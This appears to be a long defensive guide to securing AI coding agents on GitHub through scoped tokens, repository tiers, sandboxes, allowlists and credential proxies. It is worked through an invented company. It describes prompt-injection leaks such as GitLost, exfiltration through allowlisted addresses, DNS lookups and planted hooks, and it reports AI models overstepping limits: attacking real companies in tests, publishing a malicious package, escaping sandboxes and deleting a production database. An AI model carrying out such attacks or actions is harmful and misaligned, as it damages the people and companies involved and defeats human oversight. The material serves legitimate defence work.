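The hold slows the agent down, because it cannot learn whether its tests pass in CI until someone approves the run. GitHub therefore added a setting in March that lets repository administrators remove the hold, though it stays on by default (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that without the hold, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its CI secrets. Removing it can thus defeat the one-branch limit, which applies to the agent's credential but not to those of the CI jobs it triggers.

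These are the defaults that a company should check, since an administrator may already have changed them:

| Setting | Default | What an administrator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Availability of the agent | Off for Business and Enterprise plans, on for paid individual plans | Once on, it works in every repository that nobody has opted out |
| CI jobs on the agent's changes | Wait for a person with write access | Let them run at once |
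| Approval by Copilot's code review | Does not count towards merging | Let it count, for all files or for chosen paths |
| Automations that respond to events | Ignore events from people without write access | Let those events start the agent |

The first row deserves the most attention. GitHub explains that administrators exclude repositories after turning the agent on. The invented company would have to exclude every repository where it does not want the agent, including any new ones. The setting that turns the agent on may also have moved. According to *GitHub Copilot*, in the German magazine Digital Magazin, GitHub planned to use one policy for both the agent and Copilot's chat on GitHub's website and mobile app, from 28 September 2026 at the earliest. A company that had allowed chat and blocked the agent should check which of those settings still apply.

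By default, the assistant in Agentic Workflows can only read, and separate jobs make the changes it requests, an arrangement called staged writes. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. GitHub's guide describes a strict mode that rejects direct write permissions. A company that uses Agentic Workflows should turn on strict mode and review custom jobs as it would any other CI job that holds a token.

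### GitLost and the limits that reading needs

In July 2026 an assistant that could not change code leaked a file from a private repository. The security firm Noma Security named the flaw GitLost. Levi's *GitLost* describes an Agentic Workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The assistant read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

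Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a colleague. It included a question about a file in a private repository. The assistant fetched the file and published its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, but they did not prevent it.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration, so nobody was harmed. The private file was a short introduction to a test project, but the same access would have exposed a valuable file just as easily.

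MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's configuration. The listed permissions allowed the workflow to read its own repository and write only one comment. However, the assistant had wider access through a separate token that the researchers had created and given to its GitHub connector. Someone who reviewed only the listed permissions would have approved the workflow.

Some developers blamed Noma, arguing that its researchers had chosen to create a broad token and give it to an AI, and that GitHub already advised users in its documentation to grant access to the fewest repositories necessary. GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not respond to a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. It also had not added a note that Noma had proposed, warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's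 AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from a data-security vendor, states that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards. MCP Directory found no code fix when it published its account.

The critics are right about the cause, but that makes the case more relevant to a company choosing its own settings. The invented company used one token for its whole organisation, which is easier to manage than many narrow ones. Noma's test does not measure how many real companies do the same.

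A better model might have refused Noma's request, but the configuration that MCP Directory reproduces already names Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 injection attempts in the constrained coding test mentioned earlier. The request was a plausible question from an apparent colleague, and the assistant's job was to answer questions in issues. A model can hardly identify such an answer as improper without information about who is asking and who will see the reply.

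The leak required private data, text from an outsider and a way to publish. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he applied the term to an earlier attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, in which a malicious issue in a public repository led an assistant to reveal private information through GitHub's official connector. Removing any one of the three elements prevents this kind of leak.

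Access to private data is usually the easiest thing to remove from a coding assistant, because the assistant has to read issues to do its work and public repositories give it many places to publish. An assistant that answers questions about a public project rarely needs to read a private one. If Noma's assistant had held a token for only the public repository, it could have obeyed the request completely without revealing anything private. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma also recommends restricting what an agent can post publicly. Requiring a person to approve replies would do this, but answers would be slower.

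An assistant with only read access may still find a credential that lets it write, because old commits sometimes contain passwords that nobody has replaced. Each extra repository also adds people whose text the assistant may read. Companies have often been relaxed about internal read access because only employees had it. In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra comments that a private repository worked as a boundary only while every reader was a human employee.

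### What one stolen token reaches

The invented company replaces its shared token with three installed apps, one for each tier. When a session starts, a small service outside the sandbox checks who requested it and issues a token for the one repository the task concerns. Internal and deploying sessions can also get a second, read-only token for the shared build scripts. The table lists the new permissions.

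| | Non-production (25) | Internal (12) | Deploying (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start a session | Any developer | Developers with write access to the repository | Members of the team that owns the repository |
| What the assistant can read | The task's repository | The task's repository and the build scripts | The task's repository and the build scripts |
| What it can change | Unprotected branches, pull requests and issues | Unprotected branches and pull requests | Unprotected branches and pull requests |
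| What no token permits | Changing settings, secrets or workflow files | The same | The same |
| Token lifetime | One hour, renewable while the task runs | The same | One hour, renewable once |
| CI on a new branch | Runs at once | Waits for a person | Waits for a person |
| Approval before a merge | One person other than the requester | The same | One person other than the requester, from the owning team |

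Changes to the four kinds of sensitive file need the owner's approval in every tier. CI can run immediately in the non-production repositories because their jobs hold no credentials worth stealing. If somebody adds such a credential, the repository has to move to another tier. A developer who needs a workflow file changed makes the change personally.

Before the change, one stolen token could read from and write to all 40 repositories, including the three that deploy. A stolen session token can now write to only one. Since 400 of the 5,000 monthly sessions work on repositories that deploy, a token stolen from a random session has an 8% chance of giving write access to one of those three. An attacker would probably not choose at random, but would still have to compromise a session in one of them or persuade someone to start one there.

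By the same arithmetic, the number of sessions a month that contain hostile text and have access to a deploying repository falls from 50 to about four. The assistant can still propose a harmful change to the repository in those four sessions, so the approval rules matter most there.

The apps' private keys now need more protection than any token, because whoever holds a key can request new tokens for every repository where that app is installed:

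| Stolen credential | Repositories it can change | Deploying repositories among them |
|---|---|---|
| Old shared token | 40 | 3 |
| New session token | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Key of the non-production app | 25 | 0 |
| Key of the internal app | 12 | 0 |
| Key of the deploying app | 3 | 3 |

If the company had used a single app, one stolen key would again have given access to all 40. Using three apps limits this risk only if the company stores their keys separately, so it runs the deploying app's token service on a separate machine with a different administrator. Assistant sessions can contact either machine only to request the token their task allows.

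## Setting up non-production repositories

The company applies its loosest rules to its 25 non-production repositories. Any developer can start a session in them, and CI runs the assistant's code as soon as it arrives. These rules are safe only if nothing in the repositories can be used to reach customers or live systems.

Labelling an environment as non-production does not stop an assistant working there from reaching production. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database to an assistant working in its staging environment, a copy of the live system for trying out changes. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the assistant, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit an obstacle during a routine task and deleted the database and its backups. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database.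 Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the assistant found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment. Railway recovered the data, and customers can now undo such deletions for 48 hours.

### A test and a checklist

A repository is non-production if a stranger who took it over completely could make the company lose only development work or the secrecy of the code. The stranger could read every file and every old version, push any change and run any program in the CI jobs. The repository fails this test if that access would let the stranger reach a live system, a customer or a customer's data in any number of steps.

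The links that make a repository fail are often hard to see from inside it:

| Hidden link | How it leads to production | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared CI machines | One repository's job can leave files or programs for another's | Which machines ran recent jobs, and what else ran on them |
| Shared caches | A release job may load a file that a test job stored | Who can write to each cache that a release job reads |
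| Organisation-wide secrets | One stored credential serves many repositories | Which repositories can use each secret, and what it permits today |
| Deploy keys | A key stored in one repository can open another | Every key that a deploying repository accepts, and who holds it |
| Internal packages | A live product imports code built in the repository | The dependency lists of all deploying repositories |
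| Automatic synchronisation | A scheduled job copies files into a live product | Scheduled jobs on both sides, and on servers elsewhere |
| Real customer data | A leak harms customers even if no code ever leaves | Test files, database copies and old versions of both |

Much of this checking has to start from the production side. If the customer website imports a prototype's files, the website's dependency list will show it, but the prototype's own files may not.

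Organisation-wide secrets are easy to miss because a repository can get access to them without anyone adding them to it. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, an organisation can share a secret with all its repositories, only the private ones or a chosen list. When GitHub (2020) announced the feature, it said that a new repository could use any organisation secret by default. The audit should also cover the separate secret store for Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, because organisations can share those secrets across repositories too.

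A CI job receives a secret only if its workflow file names that secret, but an assistant that can change the job's tests can access any secret the job loads.

A deploy key is a credential for a single repository, and a job in another repository can use it. GitHub's *Compromised runners* recommends deploy keys over personal tokens for access between repositories, because an older type of personal token gives access to every repository its owner can reach. But anyone who controls the job can still use the deploy key to access the repository it belongs to. A prototype that stores a key with write access to the billing repository therefore doesn't count as non-production.

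### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that a misconfiguration had left some of its test environments connected to the internet. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the environments for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Neither company had known about the connection, and Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

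Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

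Mythos 5 found an invented set-up guide that told employees to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Nobody had registered a package under that name, so the model registered one and put malicious code in it. The package ran on 15 real systems and exposed a security vendor's credentials. PyPI removed it within an hour.

The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

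Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models had acted on false information. In its September assessment, it withdrew much of that excuse. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention the possibility, but did not significantly change what it did.

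A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to upload. The model stopped 90% of the time if a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. A line in a README stating that a repository is for testing only would probably lose its effect in the same way.

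Telling an assistant that its surroundings are fake may even make matters worse. Anthropic recreated the package incident as a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. They were in fact simulated, which is one reason Anthropic hesitates to apply these rates to real work.

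Some models also try to cross their sandbox boundaries outside hacking exercises. In simulated software, data and operations tasks, Mythos 5 did so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic designed these scenarios to provoke such attempts, so rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer, the environment's configuration. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real runs begin. It also wants boundaries written as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than claims ("you have no internet access"). The instruction still applies if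 the connection turns out to be open, which would make the claim false.

A company can test a non-production repository's isolation by running a job there that tries to contact the live billing system, load a file from the release job's cache and push to another repository. Every attempt should fail. The company should then check that the same attempts succeed from somewhere that does have access, because a mistyped address would also make them fail. It needs to repeat the tests after any change to CI machines, secrets or organisation settings. The tests cover the repository's connections, and the running assistant has to be isolated separately.

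### Building the separate environment

The simplest way to avoid inherited links is to put non-production repositories in a separate organisation, the account that owns a group of repositories and their shared settings. Two links can remain after the move. A large company may run CI machines that serve several organisations, and a developer's personal token may cover every organisation they belong to.

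The next step is to copy the code. If nobody needs the history, the safest option is to copy only the current files into a new repository. Otherwise, the company should scan every commit for secrets and revoke any it finds, because an assistant may look at old commits. Anthropic has seen Claude search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test.

Test data should be invented from scratch, because real records with the names removed can still identify a customer through an unusual purchase or address. The names in invented data also need care, as the Anthropic incidents showed. Web addresses should use domains reserved for examples, such as example.com, and package names should belong to a registry or namespace that the company controls. If a set-up guide mentions a public package that doesn't exist, anybody can register it. Anthropic also recommends trying unvetted outside tools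 on fake data first.

CI jobs in non-production repositories need their own machines and caches. GitHub's hosted service runs each job in a clean virtual machine, but GitHub does not guarantee this for machines that a company operates itself. GitHub noted in 2022 that many organisations stored secrets for production deployments on such machines.

A company that operates its own machines can divide them into groups and decide which repositories may use each group. GitHub's *Managing access to self-hosted runners using groups* explains that a new machine joins the default group unless somebody specifies another, so a machine meant for releases can become available to prototypes by mistake. Destroying a machine after each job is only a partial safeguard, because GitHub cannot guarantee that an ordinary self-hosted machine takes only one job. GitHub offers a type that accepts at most one job,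 but the company still has to provide a clean environment each time.

The next step is to add canary tokens, which are fake credentials with no proper use, so any use of one signals a compromise. Suitable places include a configuration file that ordinary tasks don't need, an old commit and a CI job's secret store. Each token should be unique, so that an alert shows where somebody found it, and should grant no access. Tests and secret scanners that try out credentials automatically will cause false alarms unless the company excludes the canaries.

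A canary token does not reveal an assistant that reads it but does not use it. It may also fail to trigger if the sandbox blocks the address where the assistant tries to use it, so the blocked request should raise a separate alert. A distinctive phrase can do the same job for text. After Anthropic's phishing exercise in February, staff shared the malicious prompt on Slack, which some internal agents read. The company added a canary string to the discussion so that it would notice if any agent picked up the text.

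Finally, only a person should move code into a live product. A developer reads the change, copies it to a branch of the production repository and opens a pull request marked as the assistant's work. The usual approval rules then apply. No credential held on the non-production side can write to production. If the non-production copy needs updates from the original, a job on the production side sends them, and that job never runs code from the copy.

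Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer built Terok, an open-source tool that works much like this (*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, 2026). It creates a separate copy of the repository for each task, where the assistant can commit, branch and merge freely. The user decides which commits go to the real repository and when updates come in. This lets the user review the finished result instead of every step, but Vyskočil and colleagues concede that the review is still a burden and that a covert change is hard to spot.

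### Scratch repository, mirror or live project

A company can try out an assistant in a scratch repository with invented code, a mirror of a real project, or a live project where mistakes do little harm, such as a staff lunch rota. The rota belongs in the internal tier because people depend on it.

| | What it teaches about the assistant | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch repository | Whether it can do simple tasks within its permissions | Very little, if the isolation works |
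| Mirror of a real project | How it handles the company's own code, tests and conventions | Leaks of confidential code, or of secrets and data left in the copy |
| Low-stakes live project | How it deals with real requests, and how carefully colleagues review its work | Small but real harm to the people who use the project |

A scratch repository is the best place to test the limits on an assistant, since a failure there does almost no harm. It is a poor guide to how the assistant will behave in real work, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may act more recklessly, as in Anthropic's simulations, while one that suspects it is being tested may behave better.

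For most companies, the mirror offers the most information for the risk. The invented company can give the assistant a tax bug that a developer fixed last spring and compare the two fixes. The mirror's history has to stop before the developer's fix, or the assistant could find the answer there. The task must also be possible. Anthropic warns that models look for ways around a task they can't complete, so a mirror needs harmless stand-ins for any live services its tests depend on.

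Reviewers may read less carefully once the assistant's work becomes routine, and only a live project can show whether this happens. It therefore makes sense to try a live project after a mirror repository. How much the assistant's good conduct should count towards wider access is a separate question.

### Four hidden links among 25 repositories

The company now audits its 25 non-production repositories with the checklist. It had earlier sorted them mainly by their current files and the names of their credentials. The audit also covers organisation settings, CI machines, outside servers and old commits, and it finds four repositories with links to production.

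| Repository | Hidden link | Why the sorting missed it | What the link exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-test scripts | A test job loads an organisation-wide secret | Its name calls it a test key, but somebody had replaced the value with a live one | The cloud account that runs the live billing system |
| Browser experiment | Its jobs share a long-lived machine with the mobile app's release job | An administrator added the machine later and left it in the default group | The key that signs app updates for every customer |
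| Translation drafts | An office server copies new text to the customer website every night | The copying script is in neither repository | Text and links on the live website, with no approval |
| Tax-rule prototype | An old commit contains 1,800 real invoices | The current files contain only invented ones | Customers' names, addresses and purchases |

Suppose these four repositories account for 400 of the 5,000 monthly sessions. If one session in a hundred contains hostile text, four such sessions a month could have reached customers or their data through the hidden links. The three deploying repositories also had four, so the true total was about eight a month, twice what the company had calculated after narrowing its tokens. The four additional sessions were also less protected, because CI in non-production repositories doesn't wait for a person.

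The company requires approval for CI runs in all four repositories until it has removed the links. It revokes the live cloud key and gives the load tests one that works only in a test account. It replaces the app's signing key, rebuilds the shared machine and reserves it for releases. It removes the translation script's exemption from the website's branch rules, so the script now has to open a pull request. For the tax-rule prototype, the company creates a new repository without the old history, deletes the original and checks the session logs for any sign that an assistant opened the invoices.

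All 25 repositories now pass the isolation tests, which the company runs every week. The shared build machine had joined the default group only 11 days after the original sorting.

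## Confining the assistant while it runs

The weekly isolation tests cover what CI jobs in the non-production repositories can reach. The assistant also runs its own commands, on a machine that may hold far more than the repository. A developer's laptop often has cloud logins, private keys and the code of every project its owner works on. The assistant that deleted PocketOS's database found its token on a machine like that.

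A sandbox confines the assistant while it runs, but fewer than 40% of the 68 coding assistant users surveyed for *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) ran their assistants in one. Prasakis recruited them informally, partly through his own contacts, so the figure is only a rough guide. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding assistants, lists at least four that had no sandbox in July. Claude Code had one, but users had to switch it on.

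### What a sandbox has to limit

Besides files, programs and network addresses, a sandbox has to limit which credentials the assistant can use.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The credentials were in the file where Amazon's cloud tools store their keys. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment could have stopped the leak. Restricting file access would have kept Claude from reading the keys, and restricting network access would have blocked the upload no matter who asked for it.

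Either limit would have been enough that day, but neither is enough in general. With file limits alone, a compromised assistant can send out everything it is allowed to read, including the code it is working on. With network limits alone, it can change a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run with ordinary internet access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives this as the reason Claude Code has both.

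Reading and writing need separate rules. In May, Anthropic said that Claude Code's sandbox allows reading, confines writing to the project folder and denies network access by default. With those settings, Claude could still have read the keys in the February exercise, and only the network limit would have kept them from being sent out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes network limits and a ban on writing outside the project mandatory, but only recommends a ban on reading outside it. A company whose laptops hold credentials for live systems should make the reading ban mandatory too.

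The operating system, or something beneath it, has to enforce limits on the programs an assistant runs. The assistant's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but, as NVIDIA points out, it cannot monitor or control what the resulting program does. A list of forbidden programs is also weak, because another program can often do the same job. Operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

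The sandbox also has to enclose the whole assistant. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file-editing tools, connectors and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) run directly on the machine. Anthropic therefore advises against relying on this sandbox alone for unattended work, and offers a separate sandbox runtime that encloses the entire program. Similarly, GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent covers processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but GitHub warns that it does not cover connectors or set-up steps.

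### Four kinds of sandbox

An operating-system sandbox restricts an ordinary program with the system's own controls, through tools such as Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. A container gives the program its own files and a separate view of the machine. Google's gVisor adds a user-space kernel that intercepts the program's requests to the operating system and handles most of them itself. A micro-VM is a small virtual machine with its own operating system.

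The start-up times in the table come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes an operating-system sandbox that starts in about 6 milliseconds. Wang and Zheng measured only their own sandbox and Docker, the most common container software, so the other times are approximate.

| | What separates it from the machine | Start-up | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules in the machine's own kernel | About 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Works with the developer's existing tools and files |
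| Container | A separate view of the machine, on the same kernel | About 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | Familiar to most teams, but somebody has to build an image |
| gVisor | A second kernel that handles most requests | About 200 ms | Some build tools run slowly or fail |
| Micro-VM | Its own kernel, on virtual hardware | About 100 ms (Firecracker) | Needs a machine that supports virtualisation, and a way to share files |

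The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and devices. Sandboxed code that shares the machine's kernel can escape through a flaw in that kernel. Code in a micro-VM would also have to break through the virtual hardware. NVIDIA therefore prefers full virtualisation to gVisor, and gVisor to a shared kernel.

Counts of published flaws do not follow that order. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products. In the period studied, it counted four flaws that could let code escape from runc, the program that runs Docker's containers, two in Firecracker and none in gVisor. A product may have no published flaws simply because nobody has looked for them. Of 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited, code could reach 5 under gVisor, 11 in the container product and between 7 and 12 in the three micro-VM products.

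A neglected micro-VM may be a worse choice than a well-maintained container. Two of the micro-VM products had not updated their underlying software for 399 days and at least 471 days, so they lacked fixes for serious flaws. The container product was up to date. Delays like these matter more now that models can find and exploit flaws themselves. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that used a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox and reach the internet, where it hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

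Start-up time should rarely decide the choice if each session gets one sandbox. If a micro-VM starts in a tenth of a second, the invented company's 5,000 monthly sessions would add up to about eight minutes of start-up time a month. Loading software takes much longer. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a wait of 17.4 seconds for a container with three large Python packages, including 15 seconds to download and unpack them. Over 5,000 sessions that comes to about 24 hours, most of which the company can avoid by keeping the image on the machine. Start-up time matters more if every command gets a new sandbox, because an assistant may run dozens of commands a minute and a third of a second each time becomes noticeable.

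For a developer working on a laptop, an operating-system sandbox around the whole assistant is usually the best compromise. Prasakis's respondents complained about set-up and about sharing files with the sandbox, and both are easier without a virtual machine. If the laptop holds credentials for live systems, the company should use a micro-VM or move the work elsewhere.

A CI job on a hosted service may already run in its own fresh virtual machine. A second one inside it would add little protection, and limits on the job's network access and credentials are more urgent. On a company's own long-lived machines, each job should run under gVisor or in a micro-VM.

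An unattended agent should run in a micro-VM that the company destroys after the task. Nobody is watching for mistakes, and the agent may run for hours. Reused sandboxes also accumulate code and credentials from earlier work. But a micro-VM hides the agent's activity from the company's usual security software, so the company needs to monitor it separately.

All four kinds are weaker if something outside the sandbox can grant exceptions. Claude Code can run a command outside its sandbox, and Anthropic warns that an injected prompt or a tired user may cause this. NVIDIA says every exception should need a fresh approval, because a later attack could reuse a stored one. Allowing no exceptions is safer for unattended work, and Anthropic documents a way to start Claude Code so that it cannot retry a blocked command outside the sandbox.

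### What an approved address allows

The safest network rule is to allow no connections, but the assistant has to reach its model and often needs packages. A company cannot always download every package in advance. In 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first step. The usual compromise is an egress allowlist, a list of the outside addresses the sandbox lets the assistant contact.

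The network allowlist for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, included Anthropic's own address because the product cannot work without it. Someone outside the company then reported a way to get files out through that address. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The virtual machine around Claude worked as intended, but the network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

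Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address, not just as a permitted destination, as it had before. Anthropic's own address serves the model but also accepts file uploads to any customer's account. The company therefore added a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, which passes a request to Anthropic only if it carries the token issued to the virtual machine sending it, so requests with anyone else's key fail. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from another site.

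Other common allowlist entries look riskier on this view. Anthropic warns that approving all of github.com may let data out, and GitHub stores whatever its users upload. The default allowlist for GitHub's Copilot agent includes the package registries of twelve programming languages. A registry that lets anyone publish could receive stolen code as easily as it supplies packages. Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to one of these registries.

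A company can narrow an allowlist entry from a whole domain to a single path. GitHub's firewall accepts both kinds of rule, and a domain rule also admits every subdomain. To check paths or accounts, however, a proxy has to read the request, and encryption normally hides everything except the site's name. The company therefore has to make the sandbox trust a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic, and some programs will not accept that certificate. For packages, a simpler solution is an internal mirror that allows downloads but not uploads.

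### Credentials that stay outside

A credential proxy prevents the assistant from leaking the real key by keeping it outside the sandbox. The assistant has only a stand-in, which is useless if stolen. When the assistant sends a request, the proxy, which also runs outside the sandbox, checks where the request is going and whether the session is allowed to make it. If both checks pass, the proxy replaces the stand-in with the real key and forwards the request. The assistant receives the reply without seeing the key.

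When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy of this kind handles its GitHub traffic. According to Anthropic, the proxy confirms that a push is going to the session's own branch before attaching the GitHub token. Docker's sandboxes also add keys to requests only after they leave the virtual machine. If the employee in the February exercise had used such a setup, the file that Claude sent out would have contained nothing of value.

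A credential proxy stops a compromised assistant from stealing a token, but the assistant can still misuse it for as long as the session lasts. A proxy that forwards any request with an administrator's token gives the assistant an administrator's powers. The narrow tokens described earlier are still necessary, and the proxy can restrict the assistant further by allowing only particular actions.

### How Tracekit Box works

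*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that combines a micro-VM, an egress allowlist and a credential proxy. Each job gets its own Firecracker micro-VM, which has no network card and can exchange data with the host machine only through a few channels that the host controls. A separate program called the signer approves or refuses what passes through these channels and keeps a signed record that the assistant cannot alter.

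Suppose the assistant needs to install a package, change some code and comment on a GitHub issue. The host first copies the project into the micro-VM, leaving out git's internal folder and any files that usually hold credentials. The host starts the assistant's command only after the signer has approved it.

The assistant then requests a connection to the package registry. If the registry is on the allowlist, the host looks up its IP address and stops if the address belongs to a private network or to the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. The signer then has to approve the connection. The proxy connects to that exact address and confirms that the encrypted connection names the same site. If the site is not on the allowlist, a person also has to approve it within two minutes.

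The host does not look up an unlisted site's name until then, because the lookup itself can carry data out. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover. A machine inside Tracekit Box cannot make lookups.

To comment on the issue, the assistant uses a placeholder for the GitHub token. The owner has tied the real token to one site and one header (a labelled field at the start of a web request), and the proxy inserts it only there. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It also removes the real token from replies, in case the site repeats it.

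The host receives the changed code as a patch, a list of differences from the original. It checks that it interprets the patch just as git does, and then the signer examines every file. The host writes nothing unless the signer approves all the files. Files that control CI, git or an editor also need the owner's explicit consent. If the signer stops responding, the host refuses every new command and connection.

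All 13 of the system's end-to-end checks passed in October. They took 28.5 seconds, including downloading an image and starting the machine. One check confirmed that the micro-VM had no network card. Another sent a token to a test site, which received the real value although the micro-VM held only a placeholder. A third put the placeholder in the wrong header, and the proxy blocked it.

Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it misbehaves. This exposed nine flaws, all of which the project has fixed. Six were in the proxy, and the most serious could have made it send a real token to the wrong site while recording that the token had gone to the right one. The flaw in Anthropic's case was also in a proxy the company had written itself. A company that builds its own proxy should expect to spend most of its testing on it.

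The checks were scripted, each covered one example of a rule, and the evidence comes from the system's own developer. No study has yet placed a capable model inside the micro-VM and instructed it to escape. This first version also runs Firecracker without its jailer, an extra layer for confining code that breaks through the virtual hardware. The record covers activity inside the micro-VM only when it involves one of the channels.

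Tracekit Box also does not filter what the assistant sends to an approved site, so it would probably not have stopped the upload to the attacker's Anthropic account. Its advantage over Anthropic's fix is that Ghosh keeps every check on the host, because a compromised assistant may control everything inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's new proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine, so its protection depends partly on the assistant not gaining full control there.

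### Files that do harm later

A sandbox can work perfectly and still let the assistant cause harm after the session. Many development tools automatically run files they find in a project. An editor may start a task when a developer opens the folder, git runs small programs called hooks when somebody commits or pushes, and CI runs the project's build scripts. If the assistant changed one of those files inside the sandbox, the tool later runs it outside, with the developer's credentials and network access. Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* treats what the host later does with such files as part of the sandbox's boundary. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports a test in which a command sandbox stopped none of eight such attacks once a developer ran the planted files outside it.

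Reviewing the assistant's changes does not always help. Docker's *Workspace trust* points out that git hooks do not appear in git's list of changes, so a developer has to inspect them separately. Putting the assistant's work on another branch does not help either if the assistant can still write to the whole repository folder.

Some sandboxes make the most dangerous files read-only. Anthropic's sandbox runtime prevents changes to the project's hooks, its connector settings and the files that a shell runs when it starts. On a Mac, the runtime checks each write. On Linux, it lists the files to protect only once, when the session begins, so the list does not cover a repository that the assistant creates or copies later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session has created. The sandbox should also protect the assistant's own settings, because a changed setting could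 make the next session run commands outside the sandbox.

Giving the assistant a private copy of the repository and taking back only the changes somebody wants is safer still. Docker can mount the real repository as read-only and let the assistant work on a copy inside the virtual machine. Any hooks planted in the copy stay in the virtual machine and are deleted with it, because git does not include hooks when it pushes a branch. Git does push editor tasks and build scripts, which are ordinary project files, so they still need a check.

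The same problem arises when a developer opens someone else's repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. A developer who opened a repository to review a pull request could have run an attacker's command without agreeing to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads those settings.

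A repository that contains no malicious code can also be used in an attack. In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network, demonstrated an attack in which an assistant followed a project's ordinary set-up instructions and gave an outsider control of the developer's machine. The harmful part arrived from elsewhere during set-up, and Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that neither a code review nor a scan of the files would have revealed it.

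0DIN recommends that assistants show what a command will really run, and that developers treat set-up instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code. A sandbox can limit an attack without recognising it. Blocking unapproved connections, including name lookups, should keep the harmful code from reaching the sandbox, and keeping credentials out of it would leave little to steal for an attacker who did get in.

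### A sandbox for the billing repository

The company uses its strictest sandbox for the billing repository because changes there can reach every customer. Sessions no longer run on developers' laptops.

| | Setting for billing sessions |
|---|---|
| Isolation | A new micro-VM on a company server for each session, destroyed after two hours at most |
| Files | A private copy of the billing repository and a read-only copy of the shared build scripts |
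| Programs | No administrator rights; fixed limits on memory and the number of processes |
| Network | The model, an internal package mirror and GitHub, all through a proxy outside the micro-VM |
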